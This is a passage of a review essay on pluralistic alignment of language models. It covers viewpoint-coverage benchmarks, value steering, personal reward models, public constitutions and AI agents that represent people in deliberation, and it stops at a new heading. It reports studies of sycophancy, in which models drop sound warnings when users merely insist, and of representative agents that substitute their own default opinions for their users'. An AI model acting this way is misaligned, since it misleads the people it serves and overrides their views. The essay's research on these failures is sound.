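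When a chatbot doesn't have to reach a verdict, it can set out several views and leave the user to judge. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many views models include. They asked 1,208 Americans three questions each from a set of 60, on subjects such as gun control, religion and family life. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers sorted people into groups by their votes and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 on average.

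A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. For example, the participants held six distinct viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws, which 61% supported, and a mixed position, which 5% supported, would score two out of six, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters would raise the score to 0.66.

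The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, so the models did more than repeat a single opinion. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by popularity, however, seven of the eight scored lower than an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the unweighted score to 0.69. Roughly half of the viewpoints a typical model missed therefore appeared in some other model's answer.

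A bland, centrist answer can sound neutral but leave out most of the positions people hold. On 15 political questions, the models that covered more viewpoints tended to be those that people in another study had judged more slanted. The correlation was only −0.41 across seven models, so this is weak evidence that neutrality and coverage conflict, but it suggests that developers should measure them separately.

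*Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced one way to widen the range of perspectives. Developers train several small models, each on text from a different community. The small models all comment on the user's question, and a large general model combines their comments into one answer. Developers can add a community by training one more small model, but they need a lot of text typical of that community, which may be hard to collect. Many people also belong to several communities at once.

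Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to list the perspectives itself. They rewarded it mainly for *coverage*, the share of a reference list of perspectives that its answer matched, and less for *uniqueness*, the share of its own perspectives that were distinct. Suppose the reference list has five perspectives and the model offers four, two of which are nearly the same. If the three distinct ones each match a different entry on the list, coverage is 0.6 and uniqueness is 0.75. The uniqueness reward was needed because without it the model increasingly padded its answers to match more of the list.

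Fu and colleagues then used an automated judge to score several systems on an adjusted version of the OvertonScore test:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several perspectives | 0.337 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.389 |
| Qwen3-8B after the new training, with no such instruction | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 0.441 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the human ratings, but they suggest that a small model can learn to cover nearly as many views as a much larger one, and that even the best of these systems misses more than half. The reference lists used for training are a weak point. A language model wrote the perspectives and people then reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues warn that the perspectives may lean towards majority values. A model trained this way could learn to reproduce the disagreements that another model generated.

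### Matching a population's answers

Modular pluralism can also imitate the distribution of opinions in a population by weighting each community model by the community's size. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that this assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to check. Jo instead trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, directly on how Americans answered opinion polls.

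The training penalises the model according to the probability *Q* that it gives to each answer and the share *P* of people who chose that answer:

penalty = −Σ *P*(answer) × log *Q*(answer)

The penalty is lowest when *Q* equals *P*. For the city's 40–35–25 split between need, waiting and local ties, a model that gave those three answers probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% would have a penalty of 1.84, compared with 1.08 for a model that matched the split.

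Before training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22, where zero is a perfect match. Training reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Making all the model's answers more random without training, by the single amount that worked best, reduced it to 0.17. So some of the improvement came from making the answers more random, and the rest from learning what people think.

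Training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others. A model trained on questions about politics, for instance, also came closer to the public's views on trust in institutions. This reduces the data needed, but a developer who retrains a model on one topic may unintentionally change its answers on another.

Training on the polls also made the model somewhat worse at multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the public's most common answers. That copy did better on the knowledge tests, but it broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. All these results come from one very small model, and larger models might do better.

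A model can also match the overall population well while making large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50–50 split exactly.

Training separately for each group avoids that error but creates new inequalities. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four models to give the most common survey answers of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Every group's match improved, but the gains were unequal even though groups in the same category got the same amount of training data. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly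 doubled the gap. They initially matched women less well than men, but the match for women improved about three times as much and ended up higher.

### Steering by values

Groups are a rough guide to what people value, so some researchers steer models by the values themselves. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) analyse a person's or group's writing to profile how strongly it supports or opposes each value on a list. They then put this profile into the model's instructions, on a scale from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values", and check whether the answer expresses each value as strongly as they intended.

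The last step is hard to do reliably. When Kim and colleagues asked several models to rate how strongly a text supported a value, the models disagreed on whether the text was for or against it 48% of the time. The researchers got more consistent results by having a model rank each text against others whose strength they had already estimated, but the models still disagreed in this way 29% of the time.

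Researchers tested how far instructions could shift ten models on 32 values. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changed little, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a lot in both directions. Some values were easier to steer than others. Instructions could raise the weight models gave to hedonism but barely lower it, and could hardly shift conformity either way. When the researchers set five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" dominated the answer, and the values the model was supposed to reject usually just became less prominent.

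That is a drawback for anyone whose values conflict. Suppose a resident cares a great deal about need and nearly as much about keeping promises to people who have waited. A steered chatbot may give her the opinion of somebody who cares only about need, losing the conflict between her values that Flanigan and Si wanted to preserve.

Steering does help somewhat with predicting what groups think. Kim and colleagues built profiles of 22 American demographic groups from 5% of a survey, then asked models for each group's most common answers to the survey's questions:

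| Model | Told only the group's name | Modular Pluralism | Given the group's value profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.6% | 39.3% | **59.1%** |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 43.2% | **55.7%** |
| GLM-4 | 56.8% | 47.7% | **59.1%** |

The average gains are between two and five percentage points, but accuracy fell in some cases. With Phi-4, profiles improved accuracy for religious groups from 44.5% to 57.4% but reduced it for groups defined by region, education or income. Modular Pluralism did worse than simply naming the group, although its developers might have set it up differently.

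### Inferring one person's preferences

A *personal reward model* scores answers for one user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, a single model trained on pooled preferences satisfies neither, while personal models can satisfy both.

The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model on each user's own comparisons. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compares this design with several others. Few users would make enough comparisons to train their own model. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced a method that learns from many users first and then needs only a few comparisons from a new one.

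A network called an *encoder* takes the new user's comparisons as input. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a version that can use the difference between the numerical representations of the chosen and rejected answers. The encoder produces a short list of numbers that represents the user's tastes, along with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The reward model takes this list as an extra input, so it can score the same answer differently for different users.

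To simplify, suppose there are only two types of user, in equal numbers. One type picks a blunt answer over a gentle one 80% of the time, and the other does so 20% of the time. If Clara picks the blunt answer three times in a row, the chance that she belongs to the first type rises from 50% to 98%. If she instead picks the blunt answer twice and the gentle one once, the chance is 80%.

A system can learn faster by asking the most informative questions. The 2024 method does this for individuals. For groups that are rare in a model's training data, Mahbub and colleagues found that people's answers to the questions the model was least certain about improved its predictions more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

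Even so, a few comparisons are weak evidence of a person's values. Clara's preference for blunt answers reveals little about her view of the housing list. The encoder also interprets her choices using patterns from earlier users, so if she is unlike any of them, it may represent her as more similar to them than she is. Wu and Bodhwani point out that even predicting Clara well doesn't show that the system represents the disagreements in the wider population.

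### When adapting becomes flattery

A model that learns from a person's approval may learn to agree with her even when she is wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. This can undermine the methods described above, because a chatbot that starts with several views may drop them when the user objects.

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, reported a test of this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contestable claim while asking for advice, then insists on it without giving a new reason. In one example, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The chatbot warns that the money might not be there when needed. The user complains that this is too cautious, and the chatbot replies that going ahead makes sense.

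Claude moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of its 100. Human coders judged that only 18.4% of Claude's changes of position, and 11.2% of GPT-4o's, were based on a new argument or piece of evidence. Claude acknowledged the limits of the view it was expressing in 24.7% of its first replies but only 11.6% of its second. Both models shifted towards the user's view most on personal and professional matters, where there are fewer facts to check.

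The figures probably overstate the problem. In a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so some of the movement may have been justified. Coders also had to mark unclear cases as giving in. The conversations were a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary use, and both models are now old. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found a similar pattern in open-ended answers without this kind of pressure. When the user's own belief was known, models covered fewer of the views that people had expressed.

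Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't judge pluralism only by the range of answers a model gives across all its users. A chatbot that agrees with Amina about need and with Bruno about waiting time expresses both views overall, but it gives neither of them a reason to reconsider.

Aligning models with groups can affect flattery in less predictable ways. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on factual questions and on posts from people describing disputes in which readers had found them at fault. Nothing in the tests revealed the user's group, but the effects still depended on which group's answers the model had learned from, and they often went in opposite directions. For example, a model might sound less accommodating while accepting more of the user's claims.

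Some kinds of pluralistic training seem to reduce flattery. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on plural preferences was less sycophantic on all four datasets tested. One dataset presents each dispute twice, once from each side. The new model was the least likely to tell both sides they were right, and about equally likely to make the opposite mistake of blaming both. This makes sense if flattery comes from learning what pleases the person asking, since other people's judgements can teach the model to disagree with that person.

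### Other costs of personalisation

Developers can personalise a system with little effort by using group labels, but this can lead to stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani think labels are useful for checking whether a system serves a group well, but a poor basis for assuming what a member of that group believes.

Learning about the individual avoids this problem but reduces her privacy. A profile of someone's values can reveal her religion or politics even if she never mentioned either. Federated training, in which users' raw data stay on separate devices or servers, reduces the need to collect everyone's comparisons in one place. Some risk remains, because the system still has to infer something about a person to adapt to her.

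A profile that helps a chatbot adapt to someone would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate that person. If Bruno's profile shows that he cares about fairness to people who wait, a chatbot can use it to explain a policy in terms he finds meaningful, or to make a bad policy sound fair to those people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that steering could amplify harmful ideologies. They prohibit the use of their data and methods for surveillance or political manipulation, but this restrains only people who are willing to comply.

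An answer that pleases the user can harm other people. A landlord might want an assistant that shares his dislike of tenants on benefits, and that assistant would serve him well by helping him turn Amina away. An assistant can also do harm by withholding judgment. The study of plural preferences and sycophancy includes messages from users who say they intend to do something potentially harmful, and it argues that a chatbot that avoids judging the plan may seem to approve of it.

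Personalisation also carries risks that are not visible in any single conversation. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalised content can create echo chambers and fragment public debate, and that the benefits may go mainly to people who are good with technology. These risks are plausible but largely unmeasured. They matter especially for shared decisions, because residents who have each heard only an account of the housing list that suits them will find it harder to argue about which rule the city should adopt.

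### Who sets the bounds?

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues for allowing personalisation within limits. People can legitimately disagree about how a chatbot should talk and which values should guide it, so adapting to each user can serve them better than imposing one outlook. The paper proposes three tiers, in which national or supranational rules set the outer limits, organisations can add their own, and users choose freely within what remains.

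The difference between separable and shared decisions suggests what belongs in each tier. Users have the best claim to control tone, detail and the perspective from which a chatbot answers their private questions. Rules that protect other people are a matter for law, because the user shouldn't be able to switch them off. The landlord, for example, shouldn't be able to switch off rules that protect Amina when she meets him. Companies have the weakest claim of the three when they restrict what an adult may hear for her own benefit, especially if competing chatbots have similar restrictions.

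A harder case is a user who asks never to see an opposing view. Her choice mostly affects her, so overriding it looks paternalistic. But she also votes on policies that bind her neighbours, and if millions of people make the same request, they may lose the common ground that voting depends on. A modest limit would let her have the perspective she wants but require the chatbot to say that this perspective is one of several. Vishwarupe and colleagues favour such acknowledgements. They also recognise that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason for a chatbot to change its position, and that researchers' standards may exclude reasons that other communities accept, such as lived experience.

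A model can also have limits that nobody has announced. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, the bank's past decisions had given weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. The models gave these facts less weight than the bank had, and describing the bank's policy to them did not reliably change this. Most people would welcome that limit, since lending on such grounds may be unlawful discrimination. But the bank had not set it, and a city that lawfully favoured applicants with local ties could find a similar limit in its housing model without knowing who had set it.

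## Can public deliberation or personal AI representatives give individuals a say?

People usually learn a model's limits only after someone else has set them, but some developers have asked members of the public to help write or revise the rules. Some researchers have built *AI representatives*, agents that speak, rank or vote on behalf of a particular person, so that people can take part in more decisions than they would have time for themselves.

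### A constitution written by the public

In an experiment with a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic let members of the American public write a constitution like the one it uses to train Claude. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Collective Constitutional AI*:

1. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who were representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. All of them had at least heard of generative AI, because a pilot without that condition had produced poor data.
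2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers kept the statements that did best across both groups.
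5. They reworded these statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a model on them.

To find the statements that did best across both groups, they multiplied two shares:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. The larger group had nearly twice as many members, so about three-quarters of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

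*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That seems too strong, since either group could block a statement that most participants liked. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If wheelchair users were spread evenly across both groups, they could all oppose a statement and barely change its score. More groups also lower the score. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five, which would have been below the cut-off.

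A more serious drawback is that the process leaves out contested statements. This had little effect here because most participants agreed about most of the statements. If the city's residents wrote a constitution for the housing model in the same way, they would probably approve a rule about treating applicants politely and reject any rule that made need, waiting time or local ties count double. The city would still need another way to decide how much weight each factor gets.

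The researchers also made many choices themselves. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model that ability. They left the trade-off to the model when two principles conflicted.

The researchers then trained a second model in the same way, but with Anthropic's constitution instead of the public's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes.

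More surprisingly, the model trained on the public's constitution gave answers to political opinion polls that were two to three percentage points less like Americans' own, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. People who want a chatbot to be impartial may not want it to share their views, so a poor match with opinion polls doesn't prove that a model ignores what the public wants. The public's model was a research model, and the researchers had no direct way to measure how well it followed its constitution.

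### Revising a company's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that led to changes in the rules for the company's products. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and asked for their views on cases covered by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants didn't read the document. Each saw five to 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained the ranking.

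A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and, separately, a model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article on an AI news site, the company accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but rejected requests to allow political content tailored to particular people and requests to allow erotica.

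The 80% figure may overstate support for the document. The model that applied the Model Spec had been trained on data about human preferences, and OpenAI says this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. People may therefore have agreed partly with the model's learned preferences rather than with the text. The researchers also never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised them as their own.

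In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released *CoVal*, a dataset that pairs contested requests with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so that outsiders can inspect why a crowd preferred one answer to another. The dataset makes it easier to interpret what people want, but it gives them no more control over what OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

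OpenAI had some good reasons to keep the final decision. Its reviewers considered risks that don't show up in a single conversation, such as whether a permissive rule would let somebody manipulate people on a large scale. A participant who ranks four answers to one request has no chance to consider such risks, just as Flanigan and Si's respondents could not express a concern about a whole rule by judging one case. But the company could have explained those risks to participants and asked again. Participants could advise OpenAI but could not make it follow their advice.

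### Finding statements that a group accepts

Participants in these projects voted on statements or ranked answers, but they didn't try to work out a common position. The *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built and tested in Britain, helps small groups do so. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people should settle disputes by the force of the better argument.

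Jarrett and colleagues describe a process in which three to five people each write an opinion on a divisive question, such as whether the country should adopt a universal basic income. A language model uses these opinions to draft a statement that it predicts the group will accept. Each person then criticises the draft, and the model revises it. Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 such discussions involving 2,290 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators. Google DeepMind researchers have since cited this result as a reason to let a model draft the group's policy in other experiments.

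However, participants never see one another's opinions or criticisms. Jarrett and colleagues also noticed that the machine tends to disregard criticisms that are very different from everyone else's. That helps it find a statement most of the group will like, but it treats a lone dissenter poorly. If Amina were the only newcomer in a group discussing the housing list, her objection might have no effect on the final statement, and the others would never learn about it.

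*Generative social choice*, a method developed by Sara Fish and colleagues, keeps several statements instead of one. As Lazar and Manuali (2024) explain in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, participants first write statements, judge other people's, and answer questions about their values. GPT-4 uses these responses to write new statements and predict how much each participant would like them. The method then picks a short list so that every large enough group with a shared view has a statement it likes. If the list has four places, for example, a group with a quarter of the participants is large enough. In the city where 40% put need first, 35% waiting time and 25% local ties, each view would therefore get a place.

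In a study of abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement the method assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Fish and colleagues also applied the method to rules for personalising chatbots. A list of statements that contradict each other summarises a dispute well, but a developer who wanted one rule would still have to choose between them.

### When does an agent count as representing someone?

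All these methods require people to take part themselves, for at least an hour or so. An AI representative could take part for them, if there were some way to tell whether it was representing them well.

Jarrett and colleagues propose a formal standard. They reject the idea that a good representative must say exactly what the person would have said. That demand is too strict, because some differences in wording have no effect on the result. It can also be too lax when the agent only comes close to copying the person, because small differences at each step can add up over a long discussion. They propose judging an agent by the outcome, which should be worth as much to everyone as the outcome the people themselves would have produced:

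gap = the largest difference, over all the procedures and measures of payoff considered, between the expected payoff when people take part and the expected payoff when agents do

The payoff is how much a participant values the final decision. If Bruno would rate the group's statement 8 out of 10 after taking part himself and 6 after sending an agent, the gap is at least 2. If the agent writes more politely than Bruno but the result is worth the same to everyone, the gap is zero.

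To test the idea, the researchers trained models on the Habermas Machine data to write the criticisms that particular people would have written. The machine then used these criticisms to revise its draft. Participants did everything else themselves. When trained agents replaced one person's criticism or the whole group's, the estimated value of the final statement fell little or not at all, whereas untrained models did clearly worse. In one example, a man accepted a tax on wealth but worried that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger of two trained models made the same point. The smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the statement and that the statement captured the nuances of the issue.

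No person confirmed any of this; another model estimated how much each participant would have agreed with the result. Under the outcome standard, an agent that misstated Bruno's view would look faithful in any discussion that would have ignored Bruno anyway. The formal definition guards against this by taking the worst case over many procedures, but the experiment used only one. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced just one person's criticism, even a poor agent had only a modest effect on the final statement. The researchers intended their agents for simulating discussions and say they are not advocating them as substitutes for people who must answer for a decision.

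### What an agent says when it knows too little

No one can tell an agent everything they think. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, assume that the agent fills the gaps with its own expectations about people in general:

agent's position = λ × (person's view) + (1 − λ) × (model's prior expectation)

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose Amina and Bruno have to agree how many points out of ten the housing list should give for waiting. Amina wants 2, Bruno wants 9, and the model predicts that people will want 5. If they took part directly and split the difference, the result would be 5.5. Suppose instead that agents represent them, and Amina tells hers a lot (λ = 0.8) while Bruno tells his very little (λ = 0.2). Her agent proposes 2.6 and his proposes 5.8. Splitting the difference now gives 4.2,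 which is closer to what Amina wants than 5.5 and further from what Bruno wants.

Chen and colleagues measure each person's loss by the squared distance between the decision and what that person wanted. The plain average of people's views minimises the total loss, so agents can match direct participation on this measure but never beat it. Agents can still be worthwhile if taking part directly takes a lot of time. In their model, people whose preferences conflict tell their agents more, because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision away from what they want. People who agree tend to say less and rely on each other's effort. The model covers only two people with one-dimensional preferences, but it suggests that personal AI representatives could put people under pressure to give up privacy to keep their influence.

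Low, Duys and colleagues (May 2026) reported on *HABERMOLT*, a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of real users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank the statements proposed by other agents. A ranked voting method picks the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

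The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match:

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its existing notes | 0.745 | 766 |
| After a fresh interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes wrote slightly less distinctive opinions, though the correlation was only 0.15. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar to each other (0.747).

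Low and colleagues suggest that the agents were partly expressing the models' own views instead of their users'. That is plausible, but 33 interviews is a small sample, and people who complete an interview about a topic may hold more unusual views on it. More varied opinions are also not necessarily more accurate, since two users may really agree. The simplest check would be to ask users to pick their own agent's opinion out of several.

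Instructions also affect how AI representatives vote. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, all four models, including GPT-4o, moved towards their own default opinions on contested policies when they acted as trustees rather than delegates. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a trustee. The match rose from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini.

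One version of the trustee instructions asked for the benefits of each option over six successive five-year periods and discounted the later ones:

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅

If α is 0.5, benefits in the last period count about 3% as much as those in the first, and if α is close to 1, they count almost equally. A model predicting how a policy will affect somebody's life in 25 years has to guess a lot, and its own opinions can influence every guess. Bruno's knee is a reason to want a representative that sometimes questions his preferences, but it would be safer for the representative to raise the matter with him before voting than to decide for him.

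### Do people want to be represented this way?

Google DeepMind put this question to real people in 2026. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans help divide a budget between four priorities on an AI policy topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each person went through three processes in random order:

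- **Direct discussion.** The participant debated the budget with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- **Personal agent.** An AI agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the debate for them.
- **Single AI.** One model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, the personal agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that personal agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining gap in fairness was not statistically significant.

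The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people completed after each process, which is the most favourable of the study's three measures of satisfaction. The standardised results imply that agents recovered about 58% of the difference between the single AI and direct participation when people compared the processes side by side, and about 40% in ratings given during the processes. Agents did better than the single AI on every measure.

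The other discussants were all simulated, so "direct discussion" meant talking to AI agents. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring an agent. We therefore can't use the study to compare agents with a residents' meeting. The study also measured whether the process *seemed* fair, and a procedure can seem fair without giving anyone the right to decide, as Stone and Mittelstadt argued about popularity.

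Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, probably in part because it had just interviewed them about the topic. Some still wanted it to argue harder for them, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". People whose agents had instructions to be less cooperative were more likely to prefer an agent to direct discussion.

That preference could cause trouble if everyone acted on it. In a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions, in which models played both the people and the agents, the researchers varied each agent's instructions. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the represented person had wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40–30–20–10 and the group split it equally, the match would be 80%, because 20% of the money would be in the wrong place for that person.

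Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Stating exact figures also helped, though less so when the figures were exaggerated. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 gained more for the people they represented than agents running on the other four models, and those running on Mistral Large gained less.

So two residents with equally good arguments could get different results because one knew how to instruct an agent or used a better model. The organisers could reduce some of these advantages by fixing the length of messages, rotating the speaking order and giving everyone the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of speaking turns, but nobody has tested this. Among the human participants, 80% said they were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

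### What delegation leaves out

Lazar and Manuali argue that even an agent that predicted its user's views perfectly would miss part of the point of democracy. Most such systems record what a person thinks at the start and treat it as fixed, but people change their minds during a debate. Lazar and Manuali accept that a system could partly solve this by consulting the user several times. Habermolt similarly lets users edit their agents' opinions at any time.

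Their deeper objection is that the user never meets the people who disagree. If Amina told Bruno what it was like to bring up her son in a shelter, he might decide that need should count for more. Even if he didn't, he might find it easier to accept losing to her. Neither happens when two agents exchange the same arguments for them. Lazar and Manuali also think taking part in politics is valuable in itself and helps people develop civic virtues, which they can't do through a proxy.

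The Google DeepMind study offers limited evidence on this. People changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and by 13.9 after sending an agent, so their views still changed when they delegated. But the study had no comparison group that simply thought about the budget twice, and nobody met a human opponent in either process. The objection that people don't meet each other applies equally to the Habermas Machine, whose participants see only the model's drafts.

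Agents may also agree too easily. Before turning to budgets, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents wrote a policy in words. All of them ended at the earliest opportunity because the agents had already agreed. Lazar and Manuali had suspected that language models' statements win support by being vague enough to hide disagreements. Low and colleagues found a related trade-off when they compared ten ways of writing a group statement. No method was judged best at both representing the agents and producing something a policymaker could act on. The judges were language models and the comparison covered only ten discussions, but the trade-off is familiar from human committees.

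Once the talking is over, some rule still has to settle what the group has decided. Lazar and Manuali want this rule to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, so that the people who lose have a reason to accept the result. A majority vote with protection for basic rights meets these conditions, and they doubt that a language model can. Somebody with enough at stake could also try to trick the model into favouring one side. The processes described so far differ a good deal on this point:

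| Process | What settles the result | Could somebody on the losing side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | A published formula, with a cut-off that the researchers chose | Mostly, since the votes and calculations are public |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Internal review | No, although the participants' rankings are public |
| Habermas Machine | A model's statement | No |
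| Habermolt | A published voting method, applied to the agents' rankings | They could check the count, but not whether other people's agents ranked faithfully |
| Google DeepMind's budget discussions | A budget written by a model | No |

This objection applies only to some designs of AI representatives. The Google DeepMind agents could have debated the budget and then let the participants vote on it. Lazar and Manuali also accept that less is at stake in rules for how a chatbot talks than in the use of state power. A user who dislikes a slightly opaque decision about a chatbot's tone has lost little, but Bruno is entitled to know exactly how the city decided to count his nine years.

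### Is it better than having no say?

Defenders of AI representatives reply that critics wrongly compare them with direct participation, when most people will never take part directly in most of the decisions that affect them. Low and colleagues point out that citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of people spends days discussing an issue, are slow and expensive and involve only a tiny part of the population. Systems like the Habermas Machine can handle many more opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back. An agent could speak for people in some of the decisions they would otherwise miss, and they could correct it afterwards.

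Anthis and colleagues add that agents could join discussions that are closed to ordinary people. Some topics would take months of training to understand, and some involve confidential information that a company or government can't share widely. They say that AI policy specialists usually work with each other and with AI tools. An agent that knows what a particular member of the public cares about would improve on this, even if it is worse than including that person directly. They recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

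This is a strong reply to the objection about civic virtue, because someone who would never have attended a meeting loses nothing by sending an agent. It also partly answers Himmelreich's point that participation takes time and money that marginalised people lack. Amina can't easily spend an evening at the town hall, but she might manage a half-hour interview.

The people with the least say may get the worst agents. Someone with little time will tell an agent little, and according to Chen and colleagues, the model's own expectations will then make up most of what the agent says. Habermolt's agents sounded most alike when they worked without a fresh interview. In the Google DeepMind study, people who already used AI and felt positive about it were the most satisfied with every process, and all the participants came from an online survey platform. To have Amina's agent speak for her, a city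 would have to pay for a proper interview, show her what the agent said, and let her withdraw it.

There are also technical limits to how many agents can deliberate together. Anthis and colleagues doubt that millions could usefully join one discussion, and suggest small committees whose proposals go to other committees for revision. It is unknown how well a minority's view would survive several rounds of revision, but the Habermas Machine's neglect of outlying criticisms is a reason to worry.

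Officials might also treat the agents' verdict as the public's own. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a population has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it. They therefore think AI-produced summaries of public opinion should guide people by showing them where they agree and disagree, but should never bind anyone. Lazar and Manuali similarly want to keep language models out of formal decisions but see a use for them in the public debate beforehand.

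Under that approach, the city could send its draft weights to the agents of a few thousand residents and find out within a day that families in shelters object to a two-year residence rule nobody on the council had thought about. Councillors would then have to talk to some of those families and vote on the rule themselves.

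## Would several decision rules serve people better than one?

The city will still have one rule however widely councillors consult, and an applicant who comes last under it has no other list to join. Job seekers who apply to many employers can end up in much the same position, because the employers may all screen them with similar software. Researchers call it *monoculture* when many decision-makers use the same or similar models, and *polyculture* when they use different ones. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same crop.

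### The case against monoculture

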